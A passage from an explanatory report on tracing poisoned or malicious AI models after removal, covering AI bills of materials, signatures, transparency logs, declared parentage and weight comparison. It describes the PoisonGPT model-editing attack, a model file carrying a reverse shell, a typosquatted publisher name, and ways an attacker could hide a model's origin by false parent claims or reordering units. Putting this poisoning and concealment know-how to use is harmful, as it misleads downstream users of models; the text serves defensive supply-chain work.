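Neither study measured how many companies keep AIBOMs or update them. The researchers generated the AIBOMs themselves, so the results show only what companies could easily obtain. The closest evidence about tracing is Nguyen and colleagues' search of open-source projects. It shows that a model's recorded name can lead to possible users, but the names were in program code rather than in AIBOMs.

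Governments have encouraged wider use of software bills of materials. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) in July with partners from more than a dozen countries, updating American guidance from 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) says it covers AI software and that organizations should produce SBOMs and request them from others. Australia's cybersecurity center, ASD's ACSC (2026), notes that AI systems may need additional SBOM fields.

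The G7's list of fields for AI bills of materials is voluntary, although some countries may require parts of it under other rules. A customer can ask a supplier for file hashes and the names of parent models, but often has to require them in the contract to be sure of getting them.

### What signatures can prove

A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check their own copy. A signature does not show where other copies are, so it can't replace an inventory.

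Signatures could have stopped PoisonGPT at the start. If EleutherAI had signed its models and the school's software had accepted only models with that signature, the software would have rejected Mithril's altered version, even if no one noticed the missing "h" in the owner's name.

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not that the file is safe. The uploader of goober2 could have signed it, including its reverse shell, with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. The owner of Open-OSS could have done the same with loader.py. A user who thought that Open-OSS belonged to OpenAI would have checked the signature against the wrong key and found no problem.

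After a removal, signatures can shorten the search. A company that finds 50 copies of a popular model can check them against the genuine publisher's key and set aside those that pass. It has to investigate the rest. Many of these may be harmless, because a converted file no longer matches the original signature and some publishers don't sign their models.

Authors can sign AIBOMs as well as model files, and the G7 list includes a field for this. The signature shows who wrote the AIBOM and that nobody has edited it since it was signed, but not that it is complete or that its author ever had the model's files.

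Some newer systems produce the record during training, when more of the facts are available. Erfan and colleagues describe one called AIBoMGen, which signs an AIBOM containing the datasets, the training environment and file hashes. Mithril's AICert uses special hardware to substantiate its records. A genuine model's record from such a system would not match a copy that someone edited later.

Another system, Atlas, uses a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but can't quietly change. If a publisher logged a model's file hashes there, the hashes would remain available after Hugging Face removed the repository. This would be most useful when an attacker takes over a genuine publisher's account, because the log would still contain the hashes of the good versions. It would help less when someone uploads malware under a new account, because they have no reason to log it.

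### Tracing derived models by their declared parents

People who train a model further can name the original in the new model's card or AIBOM. CycloneDX's field for ancestors can list several models, so it can also record the sources of a merged model. If every link is recorded, a company can trace the model in its product back to a removed one.

Declared parentage is easy to check, but its accuracy depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever wrote it. A developer who mistook PoisonGPT for EleutherAI's model would probably name EleutherAI/gpt-j-6b as the parent, and a search for models derived from PoisonGPT would then miss the developer's model. An attacker could name a false parent on purpose or leave the field empty.

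A name and version number may not be precise enough either. The CycloneDX sample lists the parent model's name and version number, 0.9.0, but no commit hash or file hash. If an attacker had controlled the parent's repository for only a few days, the company couldn't tell from such an entry whether the derived model came from a clean version or a malicious one.

Adapters identify the model they are built on more reliably. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves, and it works only with that model. Its configuration file usually names the larger model so that software can load both, and leaving out the name would inconvenience the adapter's users.

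Parentage also matters for models with malicious code. If a company's AIBOM lists goober2 as the parent of a harmless safetensors model, the entry would lead investigators to the computer that did the conversion.

### Comparing the weights

When a model has no declared parent, or the declaration is in doubt, a researcher can compare its weights with those of a suspected parent. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model stays much closer to its parent than to a model trained separately from scratch. Rounding the weights to save space changes the file hash completely but preserves most of this similarity.

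Similar weights are good evidence that two models are related, but they might not identify the right parent. PoisonGPT and EleutherAI's original differ in only one matrix, so any model derived from either would look very similar to both. To determine which one is the parent, the researcher has to examine the matrix that Mithril edited.

Call that matrix G in EleutherAI's model and S in the suspect one. PoisonGPT's version is G + uvᵀ, where uvᵀ is the change that ROME made. The researcher can find u and v by subtracting G from PoisonGPT's matrix, and then compute

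c = uᵀ(S − G)v / (‖u‖²‖v‖²)

where ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The result measures how much of Mithril's edit is present in the suspect model. If S contains the whole edit and nothing else has changed, S − G equals uvᵀ and c is exactly 1. If S is identical to the original, c is 0.

Further training also changes the matrix, which moves c a little. But ordinary training is unlikely to change the matrix's millions of entries in the same pattern as the edit. A c near 1 would therefore be strong evidence that the model came from PoisonGPT, regardless of its model card, but would not prove that the model still gives the false answer.

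This calculation needs a copy of the malicious model. Mithril left one online, but for most removed models, Hugging Face, the researchers who reported them, or the victims may have the only copies. The calculation also takes far more work than looking up a name. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of GPT-J-6B takes up about 12 gigabytes, and a company would have to compare every model of the same design that it could not otherwise account for.

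Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the units inside a layer, which does not affect the output as long as the connected weights move with them. A number-by-number comparison would then show little similarity between the two models, although a researcher who suspected reordering could try to restore the original order.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an old model's answers. The new model can learn PoisonGPT's false answer about the moon landing even if its weights bear no resemblance to PoisonGPT's. The G7 guidance counts distillation as part of a model's lineage, and a truthful declaration by the developer may be the only practical way to trace a distilled model to its source.
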